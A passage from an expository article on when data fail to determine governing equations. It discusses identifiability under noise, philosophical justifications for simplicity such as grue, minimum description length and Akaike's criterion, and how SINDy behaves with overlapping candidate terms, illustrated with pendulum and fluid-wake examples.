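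Knowing about a conserved quantity can also help, by eliminating rivals that don't conserve it. But conservation of energy isn't enough to choose between the linear system and the cubic one, because both conserve x² + y². The law has to constrain the speed too. Shumaylov and colleagues use a law that amounts to two conditions:

- the velocity is perpendicular to the position, so xx′ + yy′ = 0;
- the speed equals the radius, so x′² + y′² = x² + y².

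At each point away from the centre, these conditions leave only two possible velocities, one clockwise and one anticlockwise. The recording shows clockwise motion on the unit circle, and a continuous vector field can't switch direction without breaking the second condition, so only the linear system remains. The cubic system fails because its speed at radius 2 is 8.

Knowing the law in advance is a strong assumption, since the law nearly determines the equation. Shumaylov and colleagues acknowledge that their general theorem of this type helps only when the law alone leaves finitely many possible vector fields.

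They also prove a version that needs only the first condition, provided that the vector field's matrix of partial derivatives is skew-symmetric (flipping it across its diagonal reverses the sign of every entry). In the plane, however, the only such fields are x′ = ay + b, y′ = −ax + c. In this example, the restriction on the matrix is therefore enough for the recording on the unit circle to fix a, b and c without any conservation law.

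A known symmetry can restore uniqueness more simply. Suppose the student knows that multiplying the state by any factor multiplies its rate of change by the same factor. Every point except the centre is a multiple of some point on the unit circle, so the recording fixes the vector field everywhere. The cubic system violates this symmetry, because doubling its state multiplies the rate of change by eight. Knowing that the system has rotational symmetry would not help, because both systems have it.

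As with Koopmans's rainfall, the conclusion is reliable only if the assumption, here scale symmetry, holds. Scale symmetry implies that the time for one swing doesn't depend on its size. This is true of an ideal spring and nearly true of a pendulum making small swings, but a pendulum that swings out to 90 degrees takes about 18% longer per swing than it does for small swings.

### Noise, finite data and the choice of algorithm

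Shumaylov and colleagues suggest that the choice of benchmarks may have hidden non-uniqueness. Benchmarks for equation discovery contain many chaotic systems, for which exact data often determine the equations. A method can look reliable on these systems and still fail on non-chaotic ones. Machines that engineers want to model usually run steadily, and fluid flow behind a cylinder can settle into a regular cycle, so recordings of them may resemble the unit circle more than the Lorenz attractor. This is a good reason to distrust a benchmark made up of chaotic systems, though it doesn't show how often methods fail for this reason.

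Success on the Lorenz system also does not follow from its uniqueness, because the theorem assumes exact data. If the data contain any error, other polynomial systems can match the Lorenz equations to within the noise on the attractor and be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. One can construct them as for the sine, using the version of Weierstrass's theorem for several variables. Shumaylov and colleagues leave the effect of errors as an open problem.

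Noise also makes it harder to tell whether more than one equation fits the data. Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok (2024), in *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations*, extend the earlier criterion to noisy measurements. For linear equations, they put the values of the candidate terms in the columns of a matrix and calculate its smallest singular value, which is zero if some combination of the columns cancels exactly. Noise can make this value nonzero even when the exact columns would cancel. It affects derivatives more than other terms, because estimating a derivative means dividing small differences between measurements by the short distance between the measurement points.

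In simulations with linear equations, the test recognised unique cases until the noise level reached 0.1, but non-unique cases only up to 0.00001. For more general equations, the limits were about 0.000001 for unique cases and 0.000000001 for non-unique ones. So at realistic noise levels, the test may not detect that other equations also fit.

Pan and Bölcskei (2026), in *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data*, work out how errors in the solutions lead to errors in the equation. They assume many trajectories, with starting points spread throughout a region. They compare two equations by the largest gap between a solution of one and the closest solution of the other. For linear systems, this gap lies between two constant multiples of the difference between the matrices, so small errors in the solutions mean small errors in the equation.

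For vector fields whose steepness has a known limit, the guarantee is weaker. If the solutions agree to within a small error η, the vector fields can differ within the region by up to a constant times √η. For example, solutions that agree to within 0.0001 guarantee only that the vector fields agree to within about 0.01 times that constant. Pan and Bölcskei's simulations suggest this bound is too pessimistic.

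The amount of data the guarantee requires grows quickly with the number of variables. With three variables, halving the error in the equation requires 64 times as many trajectories, each measured four times as often. The measurement error must also fall to about a quarter of its previous level.

Trajectories may not determine the equation outside the region where they start. Pan and Bölcskei prove this for one variable with a system whose right-hand side is zero everywhere, so every solution is constant. A second system can have a right-hand side that is zero in and around the region but non-zero further away, and every solution that starts in the region is still constant. Polynomials of a known degree q are an exception. If the coefficient of the highest power is 1, exact solutions from q different starting points determine the whole equation.

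A single long trajectory needs a different analysis, because its measurements depend on one another. *Learning Ergodic Dynamical Systems from a Finite Trajectory* (2026) derives error rates for this case. The rates hold for ergodic systems, whose long-run averages are the same from almost every starting point, provided the true rule is among the candidates.

An algorithm may not find the equation even when the data fix it, because the search may stop at a poor fit or the true equation may not be among the formulas the algorithm can form. An algorithm can also find the right equation when the data don't fix it among analytic functions. If SINDy's library contains only x and y, the linear system is the only exact fit to the unit circle. If the library also contains x³, x²y, xy² and y³, the cubic system fits just as well, and SINDy can choose between them only by favoring fewer terms.

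## Whether simplicity can choose between functions that fit equally well

When several formulas fit the data equally well, people usually choose the simplest, and so do many programs that search for equations. SINDy, for example, favors equations with fewer terms. Choosing the simpler formula is a good way to avoid overfitting, but neither the sine nor the cubic overfits, so choosing between them by simplicity needs a different justification.

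The curve-fitting problem in philosophy is the general question of how much accuracy to give up for simplicity and why a simpler curve should be more likely to be right. When two curves fit equally well, only the second part of the question matters. The usual reasons for preferring the simpler curve are good within the training range. Beyond it, they depend on the language chosen to describe the curves or on knowledge of the system, which the data don't provide.

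### Grue and the choice of language

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). An object is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. If the date is in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after the date.

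Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" is a poor reason to reject the word, because whether a definition needs a date depends on the words one starts with. Let "bleen" be "grue" with blue and green exchanged. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need the date to define "green", as grue for things examined before it and bleen for everything else.

The same trick works with functions. Let p(x) equal sin x between −1 and 1 and x − x³/6 elsewhere, and let q(x) swap the two formulas. Defining p in ordinary notation requires a special rule for switching at −1 and 1, but in a notation where p and q are the basic functions, defining the sine requires a similar rule, because the sine equals p inside the range and q outside it.

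For functions, requiring continuity solves part of the problem. It excludes p, which jumps by 0.008 at x = 1 whatever we call it, but not the cubic, which is as smooth as the sine. Goodman's own solution was to trust "entrenched" words, those that people have often used in successful predictions. That also excludes p, but it doesn't decide between the sine and the cubic, because scientists have used both sines and polynomials for centuries. Bonk (2023), in *Functionspaces, simplicity and curve fitting*, counts Quine among the philosophers who grant simplicity only practical value, and Hilary Putnam among those who doubt the notion itself.

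### Giving simple laws a higher probability

Harold Jeffreys built the preference for simplicity into probability theory. In *Theory of Probability* (1939), he takes Galileo's law for a falling body, s = a + ut + ½gt², and adds the term f(t)(t − t₁)(t − t₂)…(t − tₙ), where t₁ to tₙ are the measurement times. Like the polynomial W, this term is zero at every measurement, so different choices of f give infinitely many laws that fit exactly as well as Galileo's.

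Jeffreys's argument starts from Bayes's theorem, which multiplies the initial probability of a law by the probability of the data under that law. If a law's initial probability is zero, it stays zero whatever the data, so any law that scientists could learn must start with a positive probability. The probabilities of an infinite list of laws can add up to 1 only if they shrink towards zero further down the list. Jeffreys proposed putting the simplest laws at the top.

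Mathematically, the probabilities have to shrink down the list, but the functions don't have to be listed in order of simplicity. The cubic could come first and the sine tenth.

Jeffreys also suggested measuring a law's complexity by writing it as a differential equation with whole-number coefficients, then adding up its order, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients. The sine satisfies y″ + y = 0, which scores 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. Every cubic satisfies y⁗ = 0, which scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the sine is simpler by one point. But using y″ + y = 0 requires the student to know the frequency already. A sine wave of unknown frequency satisfies yy‴ − y′y″ = 0, which scores at least 6, so it is no simpler than a cubic.

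The initial probabilities matter so much here because the data hardly change them. With noise of 0.1, a hundred measurements between −1 and 1 typically multiply the odds of the sine against the cubic by about 1.03.

### The shortest description

The principle of minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in the 1970s, replaces probabilities with lengths of messages. Suppose the student wants to send the measurements to a colleague in as few symbols as possible. She can send a formula followed by the errors it leaves. A formula that is too simple leaves large errors, which take many symbols to write down, while one that follows the noise is itself too long. The principle selects the formula that minimises the combined length of the formula and its errors.

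The sine and the cubic leave errors of nearly the same size, so the choice depends on the length of the formula. Suppose the student writes formulas in an alphabet of ten equally probable symbols, one of which is "sin". Then sin x takes two symbols and x − x³/6 takes seven (x, −, x, ^, 3, / and 6). The five extra symbols give odds of 100,000 to 1 in favour of the sine. The student would need about 38,000 measurements to get equally strong evidence from the data.

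If the alphabet doesn't include "sin", the cubic is the simpler choice however many measurements there are. No finite combination of additions, multiplications and divisions equals the sine, so the student would have to write out its infinite series.

A richer language avoids this extreme result. If descriptions can be computer programs, a short loop can add up the series to any accuracy. By a standard theorem, the shortest descriptions of a function in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This constant becomes unimportant with enough informative data, but each of the student's measurements adds only about 0.0003 natural units of evidence, so even a small constant can outweigh thousands of measurements.

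### How much noise hides the true formula

In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) measured when description length stops favouring the true formula. They chose two formulas in two variables, drew inputs at random between −2 and 2, and added noise to the outputs. The data sets had 25 to 400 points.

For each data set, a program called the Bayesian machine scientist searched for formulas. It makes small random changes to a formula, such as replacing an operation or adding a term, and keeps or rejects each change according to the description length, which is approximately

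½ × (Bayesian information criterion) − ln p(m).

The Bayesian information criterion measures the fit, with a penalty for each adjustable parameter. Each operation in a formula also lowers its initial probability p(m). Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues set the size of these penalties on operations so that, averaged over all formulas, each operation appears as often as it does in a collection of existing equations. Common operations therefore tend to have smaller penalties, which is close to a numerical version of Goodman's entrenchment. The experiment's measure of simplicity still depends on language, because the habits of the people who wrote those equations determine what counts as simple.

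Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues call a formula learnable from a data set if the search finds no other formula with a shorter description. For one of the two formulas, they generated 40 data sets of 100 points at each noise level:

| Standard deviation of the noise | What the search found |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.6 | The true formula had the shortest description |
| From about 0.6 to 2 | For some data sets, a wrong formula had a shorter one |
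| Above 2 | For nearly all data sets, a wrong formula had a shorter one |
| Above about 3 | Most formulas sampled were trivial or very simple, such as a constant |

They also derive an upper limit on the noise by asking when a constant becomes a shorter description than the true formula. For large data sets the limit is about

s = √(VN / (2Δ + (k − 1) ln N)).

Here V is the variance of the true function over the input range, N is the number of points, k is the number of parameters in the true formula, and Δ is the extra length of the formula compared with the constant. The limit grows roughly as the square root of N, so with enough data the true formula is learnable at any noise level. Learning failed close to this limit in the experiments, although Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues note that a rival other than the constant could beat the true formula at a lower noise level.

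For the student, the cubic is such a rival. Suppose the true law is A sin x with A unknown, the student has 100 measurements between −1 and 1, and the rival's initial probability is 2.7 times the sine's, so that Δ = 1. Against a constant, the formula gives a limit of 3.7, far above the student's noise of 0.1, so the student would never mistake the sine for a flat line. For a cubic of the form A(x − x³/6), V must be replaced with the mean squared gap that remains after adjusting A, and the limit falls to about 0.01. The noise is ten times too large for the data to overcome even this slight initial preference for the cubic. If the student initially prefers the sine, the right answer comes from that preference rather than from the data.

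Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues conclude that above the limit no method can learn the true formula from the data alone. This applies to neural networks and faster searches as well as their own program, because searching harder only makes a program more likely to find the wrong formula with the shorter description. A program that always returned sin x would still be right about the student's data at any noise level. But over many problems with true formulas drawn according to p(m), no method can identify them more often than one that always picks the most probable formula.

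In their tests, the selected formulas predicted new data almost as well as the noise allowed when the noise was low or high, and did clearly worse only near the transition. At high noise, even a constant could score well, because its error was small compared with the noise. The test inputs were also all between −2 and 2, so a good score doesn't show how well the formula would predict at 6.

### Akaike's criterion and what it predicts

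Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that one can justify preferring simple laws without assuming that they are more often true. They used the statistician Hirotugu Akaike's 1973 criterion, which estimates how well a family of curves will predict new data. A family's score is its log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that its best-fitting curve gives to the data) minus its number of adjustable parameters.

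Akaike subtracts the number of parameters from the log-likelihood because each parameter lets the curve follow some of the noise. On average, each one raises the log-likelihood of the old data by a half and lowers that of new data by a half, so the log-likelihood of the old data is too high by one per parameter as an estimate of that of new data.

A false model can therefore score better than a true one. Sober (2002), in *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework*, gives the example of two large populations of corn. Their average heights almost certainly differ, but assuming they are equal may still give better predictions if the samples are small. Likewise, if the student has fewer than about 18 measurements, the straight line y = ax will on average score higher than the sine y = A sin(ωx), because estimating a second parameter from so few points adds more error than it removes.

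The criterion usually cannot choose between the sine and the cubic, because the families y = A sin(ωx) and y = ax + bx³ fit equally well and, with two parameters each, get the same penalty. Counting parameters is also an unreliable measure of simplicity. A sine wave whose only parameter is its frequency can pass very close to almost any set of points between −1 and 1 if the frequency is high enough.

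Even when Akaike's criterion favours one family of functions, its guarantee doesn't extend beyond the training range. Sober lists among its assumptions that the new data come from the same true function as the old data and that the same process chooses the inputs. Forster (2002), in *Predictive Accuracy as an Achievable Goal of Science*, writes that Akaike's explanation "is limited to interpolative predictive accuracy".

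Myrvold and Harper (2002), in *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference*, illustrate the limit with a case where sines are the wrong choice. They fit sums of sines and cosines to 100 noisy measurements of the bell-shaped curve 10e^(−x²) between −1 and 1. A constant and four waves fit well, but these waves repeat every 2 units, so the fitted curve has the same height at x = 2 as at x = 0, about 10, while the true curve has fallen to 0.18.

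Another example uses the six planets known to Kepler. Under Kepler's law, a planet's period in years equals its distance from the sun to the power 3/2, with the Earth's distance as the unit. A polynomial of degree four comes within 0.002 years of all six periods, while Kepler's law misses Saturn's by 0.12. If all further data come from the same six planets, the polynomial will predict them better. But it predicts a period of about 170 years for Uranus, which is twice as far from the sun as Saturn and has a true period of 84 years.

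Simpler curves might still have smaller errors outside the range used for fitting. *Forster (2000) replication*, a notebook that repeats one of Forster's examples, fits five polynomials to noise-free values of an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to 1. It tests them just beyond the fitting range, as Busemeyer and Wang (2000) recommended for comparing models in psychology. The table gives the root-mean-square errors.

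| Polynomial | Fitted on 0 to 2.5, tested on 2.5 to 3.5 | Fitted on 0 to 3.5, tested on 3.5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Line through the origin | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Any line | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Degree two | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Degree three | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Degree four | 0.12 | 0.92 |

In the right-hand column, the simplest polynomial does best and the most complex does worst. In the left-hand column, the degree-four polynomial comes second, ahead of three simpler ones. So even for a single curve, the ranking depends on where the training range ends.

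Rabinowicz and Rosset (2020), in *Assessing prediction error at interpolation and extrapolation points*, agree that criteria like Akaike's often estimate the wrong error for such tasks, and propose alternatives intended for extrapolation. These may help choose between functions when their assumptions hold, but not when the functions are exactly equivalent. Belot (2016), in *Sober as a Judge*, questions more generally whether the good behaviour of these criteria on large samples is a reason to think that parsimony matters to what we should believe.

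### Facts about the system

The philosopher John Norton denies that any universal rule of simplicity exists. In Norton's material theory of induction, facts about a particular subject determine which generalisations are safe. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, it is reasonable to conclude that all bismuth does, because samples of a chemical element generally have the same melting point. The same inference from a few samples of wax would be just as simple but poor, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

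Norton applies this view to Akaike's criterion in *Simplicity in Model Selection* (2021). Akaike derived the penalty for extra parameters, which looks like a reward for simplicity, from assumptions about the system, above all that the true law belongs to the family under test. Norton shows why that assumption matters with a noise-free example. Three points on a straight line are more than enough to determine a unique line, but too few to determine a unique cubic. If the true curve might be a cubic, the unique line is no guide to it. The student's cubic had the same weakness, because it was the only cubic through the four exact points and was still wrong at x = 6. Sober is much more sympathetic to simplicity, but he also holds that Akaike's theorem justifies it only under empirical assumptions.

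One objection is that people must also have learned the background facts by induction. Norton argues that this doesn't recreate the traditional problem of induction, and recommends reducing the risk by learning more facts. But the facts may come from an equally narrow range of observations.

The philosopher Howard Stein asked what evidence Newton had against a gravitational force that follows the inverse-square law at the distances where the six planets move and differs wildly everywhere else. Myrvold and Harper concede that Akaike's criterion can't exclude such a force. They answer that the inverse-square law makes each orbit a measurement of the same physical quantity. For example, one can use each planet's orbit to calculate the acceleration towards the sun at 7 times the Earth's distance from it, where none of the six planets goes. The six results lie between 0.8055 and 0.8120 Earth-sun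 distances per year squared.

This agreement is impressive, but each calculation uses the inverse-square law to get from the planet's distance to a distance of 7. Stein's rival gives the same accelerations at the planets, so the same calculation would produce the same six numbers in a world governed by the rival. To exclude the rival, we must also believe that a single field surrounds the sun and follows one law at every distance. The coefficients of the polynomial for the planets' periods have no such physical meaning, so we have no similar reason to trust the polynomial between or beyond the planets.

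A physical fact could settle the student's question in the same way. Suppose x is the angle of a wheel in radians and y depends only on the wheel's position. Then y repeats every 2π, which rules out every polynomial except a constant. The value of y at x = 6 equals its value at x = 6 − 2π ≈ −0.28, which is inside the training range, so the student can read it off the existing data without choosing a formula. The value at x = 3 is still unknown, because no whole number of turns brings 3 into the training range of −1 to 1. To find it, the student needs to know more, for instance that y is the height of a point on the rim, in which case geometry gives a sine. If the data instead described the small sideways displacement of an elastic strip bent between two supports, beam theory would give a cubic.

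## What SINDy returns when candidate terms look alike

SINDy can return a sine, a cubic or a mixture of the two from recordings of the same pendulum. The result depends on the list of candidate terms, the noise and a threshold the user chooses. If some of the terms are nearly equal on the training range, better settings can make SINDy return the same equation every time, but only new data or knowledge of the pendulum can justify trusting that equation at larger angles.

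### The algorithm

Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, designed SINDy for systems whose equations contain only a few terms. It works as follows:

1. Measure the state of the system at many moments. For a pendulum, the state is the angle θ and the angular velocity ω.
2. Estimate how fast each state variable is changing, usually from the differences between successive measurements.
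3. Choose a library of candidate terms, such as 1, θ, ω, θ³ and sin θ, and calculate each term at every measured state. The results form the library matrix, with one row per moment and one column per term.
4. Use least squares to find the coefficients with which the columns add up as nearly as possible to the estimated rates of change. Each state variable has its own coefficients.
5. Set every coefficient whose absolute value is below a threshold λ to zero.
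6. Repeat the least-squares fit with the remaining terms, delete small coefficients again, and continue until none falls below λ.

A higher λ gives a shorter equation. Brunton and colleagues suggest trying several values, testing the resulting equations on held-out data, and stopping where extra terms hardly improve accuracy. With polynomials up to degree five in the library, their program recovered the Lorenz equations with coefficients within 0.03% of the true values. It also distinguished a damped linear oscillator from a damped cubic one.

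Step 2 amplifies noise. In *AutoSINDY*, Basiri and Nicholson (2026) added 1% noise to the recorded states of a damped pendulum and found errors of 62% in the estimated rates of change.

Step 5 judges a term by the size of its coefficient, which can be a poor guide to how much the term contributes. Delahunt and Kutz (2021), in *A toolkit for data-driven discovery of governing equations in high-noise regimes*, give the example of a variable x that stays near 10. The term x² has the same effect as x with a coefficient only a tenth as large, so SINDy deletes it first. Units matter for the same reason. If the student measures the pendulum's angle in degrees instead of radians, the coefficient of θ³ falls from 0.167 to 0.00005. Li, Larrañaga and colleagues (2026), in *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications*, recommend rescaling columns of very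 different sizes, though Delahunt and Kutz warn that this can create the opposite bias. Delahunt and Kutz also point out that the basic method never restores a deleted term.

### One pendulum, three libraries

Suppose the student records a frictionless pendulum that obeys θ″ = −sin θ. With two state variables this becomes θ′ = ω and ω′ = −sin θ, and only the second equation is in doubt.

Suppose the library contains only θ, θ³ and θ⁵. If the data are accurate and cover angles up to 1 radian, least squares gives coefficients of about −1, +0.167 and −0.008, as in the Taylor series of −sin θ. With λ = 0.1, SINDy deletes θ⁵ and returns a cubic. With λ = 0.2, it also deletes θ³ and returns the linear equation of an ideal spring.

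The real pendulum has a second balance point at the top, where θ = π. The cubic force −θ + θ³/6 is instead zero at θ = √6 ≈ 2.45 radians, or 140°. The energy needed to pass the balance point is also lower. The real pendulum's potential energy, 1 − cos θ, rises to 2 at the top, while the cubic's, θ²/2 − θ⁴/24, peaks at 1.5. Beyond that peak, the cubic force pushes outward and grows stronger as θ increases.

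| | Real pendulum | Cubic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper balance point (radians) | 3.14 | 2.45 | none |
| Energy barrier | 2 | 1.5 | none |
| Passes the bottom at speed 1.9 | turns back at 144° | runs away to infinity | turns back at 109° |
| Passes the bottom at speed 2.1 | goes over the top | runs away to infinity | turns back at 120° |

When the speed at the bottom is between 1.73 and 2, the real pendulum swings back, but the cubic model predicts that the angle grows without bound. Refitting after the deletion helps a little. If the angles are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the refitted cubic is −0.998θ + 0.158θ³, with a balance point at 2.52 and an energy barrier of 1.58.

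Basiri and Nicholson ran this test on a simulated damped pendulum with force −5 sin θ. The training data covered angles from −1.88 to 2.70 radians. The Taylor coefficients of this force are −5, +0.83 and −0.04, so a threshold of 0.21 should leave a cubic and one of 0.01 should also leave the fifth-degree term. They found this with polynomial libraries of degree five and seven. They scored the simulated motion by R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than predicting the average. The cubic scored 0.98 when the pendulum started at 2.64 radians, but diverged when the pendulum started at 3.04.

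The fifth-degree equation scored 0.97 when started from 3.04 radians. Its last term pulls the pendulum back at large angles, which prevents this kind of runaway. But lowering the threshold further did not keep improving the result. At 0.001, SINDy kept 36 terms from the degree-seven library even without noise, and the simulations from both starting points diverged.

If the library contains only sin θ, SINDy returns the correct form even from small swings, and its predictions hold at every angle. With 1,000 measurements of the acceleration at angles between −0.5 and 0.5, each with an error of about 0.01, the coefficient comes out as −1 with a standard error of 0.001. But the extrapolation is correct because of the choice of library. With θ as the only candidate, SINDy would return the equation of an ideal spring from the same measurements, with an equally small standard error.

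The difficult case is a library that contains θ, θ³ and sin θ together. For angles between −0.5 and 0.5, the sine almost equals 0.9999θ − 0.1643θ³, with a typical gap of 0.00001. The variance inflation factor is the factor by which this overlap multiplies the variance of an estimated coefficient. It equals 1/(1 − R²), where R² measures how well the other columns reproduce that coefficient's column. Here it is about 800 million, so the standard error is about 28,500 times larger, the square root of that factor. The same 1,000 measurements now give the sine a coefficient of −1 with a standard error of 32.

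Errors in the three coefficients compensate for one another. For example, the equation

θ″ = 31 sin θ − 32θ + 5.3θ³

can differ from the true one by a typical 0.0003 in the training range, with suitable further decimals in its coefficients. That is far below the noise. At θ = π it gives an acceleration of more than 60, where the true value is zero.

Thresholding does not solve this problem, because overlap makes the wrong coefficients large. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, one can calculate how often SINDy, with λ = 0.5, would return each equation from repeated experiments of this kind:

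| Equation returned | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| A mixture of θ, θ³ and sin θ | 92% |
| The sine alone | 6% |
| An ideal spring | 1% |

With λ = 0.1, the mixture's share rises to 98%, and about one experiment in 400 gives the cubic.

### A worked example from a course

The online notebook *SINDy for Pendulum Discovery* shows the same problem with noise-free data. It simulates a pendulum that starts at rest from 60° and obeys θ″ = −9.81 sin θ. With 14 candidate terms and λ = 0.5, the program returns

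ω′ = −0.218θ + 0.027θ³ − 9.580 sin θ.

Two of these coefficients are below the threshold, probably because of how PySINDy, the software package the notebook uses, fits the equation. De Silva, Champion and colleagues (2020) explain in *PySINDy* that the program penalizes large coefficients while it selects terms, then refits the selected terms without the penalty. When two terms overlap, a penalty on the squares of the coefficients divides the weight between them. For this swing, the penalized fit would give roughly −5 sin θ − 5θ + 0.8θ³, in which every coefficient passes the threshold. The final refit then moves nearly all the weight back to the sine but leaves the other terms in the equation.

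The notebook's claim that the result "matches the true pendulum equation perfectly" is based on a test well inside the training range. The test starts the pendulum at 45° with a velocity of 1 radian per second, so it swings only to 49°, and the largest error in the angle is 0.016 radians. After one full turn, at θ = 2π, the fitted equation gives an outward acceleration of 5.4, where the real pendulum has none. Under this equation, a pendulum that went over the top would keep speeding up.

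The notebook then removes the sines and cosines, allows polynomials up to degree five, and obtains

ω′ = −12.331θ + 4.103θ³ + 0.258θω² − 0.231θ⁵ + 0.005θ³ω².

This equation nearly matches the Taylor series of −9.81 sin θ on the recorded swing, although the two look nothing alike. Energy conservation makes ω² = 19.62(cos θ − 0.5) throughout that swing, or about 9.81 − 9.81θ² + 0.82θ⁴. Substituting this for ω² gives −9.80θ + 1.62θ³ − 0.07θ⁵. The corresponding Taylor coefficients are −9.81, +1.64 and −0.08. The substitution doesn't hold on a swing with a different energy. For very small swings, where ω² is close to zero, the equation makes the restoring force about a quarter too strong.

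In the same run, SINDy also fails to recover θ′ = ω, which is just the definition of ω, and instead returns θ′ = 4.839θ²ω − 4.408θ⁴ω. This equation makes θ′ zero at the bottom of the swing, so the simulated pendulum can never pass through that point. The deletion rule is probably the cause. On a single swing, ω is correlated with ω³, θ²ω and θ⁴ω, so the penalty can push the coefficient of ω below the threshold. SINDy then deletes the term and cannot restore it.

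### The wake behind a cylinder

Brunton and colleagues met a physical version of this problem in their first SINDy paper. When a fluid flows slowly past a cylinder, swirls break away from alternate sides. They simulated this flow with 292,500 variables and reduced it to three. Two of them, x and y, describe the oscillating pattern, and z describes how far the average flow has shifted from the steady flow without swirls. An earlier theoretical model of the wake has the form

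- x′ = μx − ay + Axz
- y′ = ax + μy + Ayz
- z′ = −b(z − x² − y²)

Here μ and b are positive and A is negative. The non-linear terms are all products of two variables, as in the Navier–Stokes equations, the general equations of fluid flow.

If b is large, z quickly approaches x² + y² and then stays close to it. The state therefore spends most of its time near the surface z = x² + y², called the slow manifold. On this surface,

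Axz = Ax(x² + y²) = Ax³ + Axy².

The library column for xz then equals the sum of the columns for x³ and xy² at every recorded moment, and the column for yz equals the sum of those for x²y and y³. Cubic equations without z therefore fit these data exactly as well as the quadratic ones. Once the oscillation has settled completely, x² + y² is constant, so even linear equations fit.

When Brunton and colleagues left out the transients that begin away from the surface, SINDy returned cubic equations for x and y and failed to find the right equation for z. When they included such a transient, SINDy returned quadratic equations. The quadratic version has fewer terms in both cases, since xz is one term and x³ + xy² is two, so SINDy's method of deleting small coefficients evidently does not always find the shortest equation.

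The transient distinguishes the two models because they predict different behavior away from the surface. Suppose the average flow starts in its final, shifted state, with almost no oscillation. In the quadratic model, the oscillation's growth rate is μ + Az, which is zero at that value of z, so the oscillation doesn't grow until z falls. In the cubic model, it grows at the rate μ from the start.

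A second test started outside the training data, with an oscillation twice as large as the settled one. The quadratic model reproduced the return to the settled state only qualitatively. Brunton and colleagues could get almost perfect agreement by allowing more terms, but the model then included higher-order terms again. In this example, choosing the best-fitting model would have meant giving up the quadratic form that the physics supports.

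### How larger libraries make it worse

The same paper gives an example where a larger library spoils a correct result. In this linear system, x and y oscillate with an amplitude that shrinks as e^(−0.1t), and z shrinks as e^(−0.3t). SINDy found the right equations when the library included polynomials up to degree two or three. With degree four or five, the solution became degenerate because combinations of powers of decaying exponentials can match other exponentials.

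Here x² + y² shrinks as e^(−0.2t), and its square, which has degree four, shrinks as e^(−0.4t). If all the starting values are 1, the average of these two exponentials stays within about 0.03 of e^(−0.3t). Products with z add more exponentials that can reduce the gap. Brunton and colleagues therefore suggest adding higher degrees one at a time until the results settle or break down.

De Silva and colleagues give similar advice: use prior knowledge of the system if possible, and otherwise start with linear terms and add quadratic and cubic ones as needed. They recommend polynomials as the default because the Taylor series of a smooth function converges quickly. They say that an unsuitable library usually produces an equation with many terms of very different sizes that still fits badly. For small swings of the pendulum, a polynomial library gives a short, accurate equation, so this warning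 sign doesn't appear. The advice therefore helps users find a good approximation on the training range, but they may stop before trying a sine.

SINDy works very well with a small library of candidate terms if the library happens to contain the right ones. Basiri and Nicholson tested it on the Duffing oscillator, whose force contains x and x³, with training data that covered only positions from 0.69 to 1.32. With polynomials up to degree three, SINDy found exactly the right terms from noise-free data. With 50 candidates, including sines, cosines and their products with polynomials, it returned wrong equations at all three thresholds they tried. With the threshold λ at 0.15, the equation had an R² of 0.987 on the training data and −1.165 on a new trajectory.

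Feng, Mangan and Jayadharan (2026), in *Ill-Conditioning in Dictionary-Based Dynamic-Equation Learning*, studied such errors in models from biology. They measured overlap with the condition number of the library matrix, which shows how strongly small errors in the data can change the coefficients. One of their systems has a prey species x₁ and two predators, x₂ and x₃. The true equation for x₂ and the one that SINDy returned from noise-free simulated data are

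- true: x₂′ = −0.1x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂
- returned: x₂′ = −0.023x₃ + 0.031x₁x₃ + 0.015x₁²x₃ − 0.02x₁x₂x₃

Both true terms are missing, and terms involving the other predator appear in their place. If x₂ is zero, the true equation keeps it at zero, but the returned equation makes the extinct predator reappear when there is enough prey and gives it a negative population when there is none.

For each wrong equation, Feng and colleagues calculated the condition number of only the missing and wrongly included terms. It ranged from about 3,000 to 800,000 for the predator–prey system and mostly exceeded 10¹⁷ for a network of chemical reactions. SINDy had replaced true terms with combinations that were almost equal to them on the data.

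Condition numbers of 10¹⁷ are beyond the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, which suggests that some terms overlap exactly. In the chemical equations, the rates of change of x₂ and x₃ are equal and opposite, so x₂ + x₃ is conserved, and a single trajectory cannot separate terms in x₂ from terms in x₃. Feng and colleagues also examined nine published biological models with 4 to 15 variables, using data interpolated from experiments, and found high condition numbers in all of them.

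### Remedies that make the choice stable

The simplest remedy is a small penalty on the squared coefficients, which PySINDy already uses. On small swings of the student's pendulum, it gives about −0.51 sin θ − 0.49θ + 0.08θ³ almost regardless of the noise. With a threshold of λ = 0.5, SINDy would then return the sine alone, which is correct. But SINDy keeps the sine and drops θ only because 0.51 is above the threshold and 0.49 is below it. That difference comes from the penalty, since the data fit equally well however one divides the weight between the two terms.

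Ensemble methods fit many models instead of one. In *Ensemble-SINDy*, Fasel, Kutz and colleagues (2022) randomly sample the measurements with replacement, so each sample contains about 63% of the measurements, some more than once. They fit a model to each sample and calculate each term's inclusion probability, the share of models that contain it. They drop terms with low inclusion probabilities and average the coefficients of the rest.

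An ensemble of models is useful when the data contain enough information but noise makes the selection of terms erratic. In tests on equations for waves, fluids and chemical reactions, the method tolerated on average 2.3 times as much noise with an ensemble as without one. In one case the single model was a linear oscillator, while the ensemble found the correct non-linear equation.

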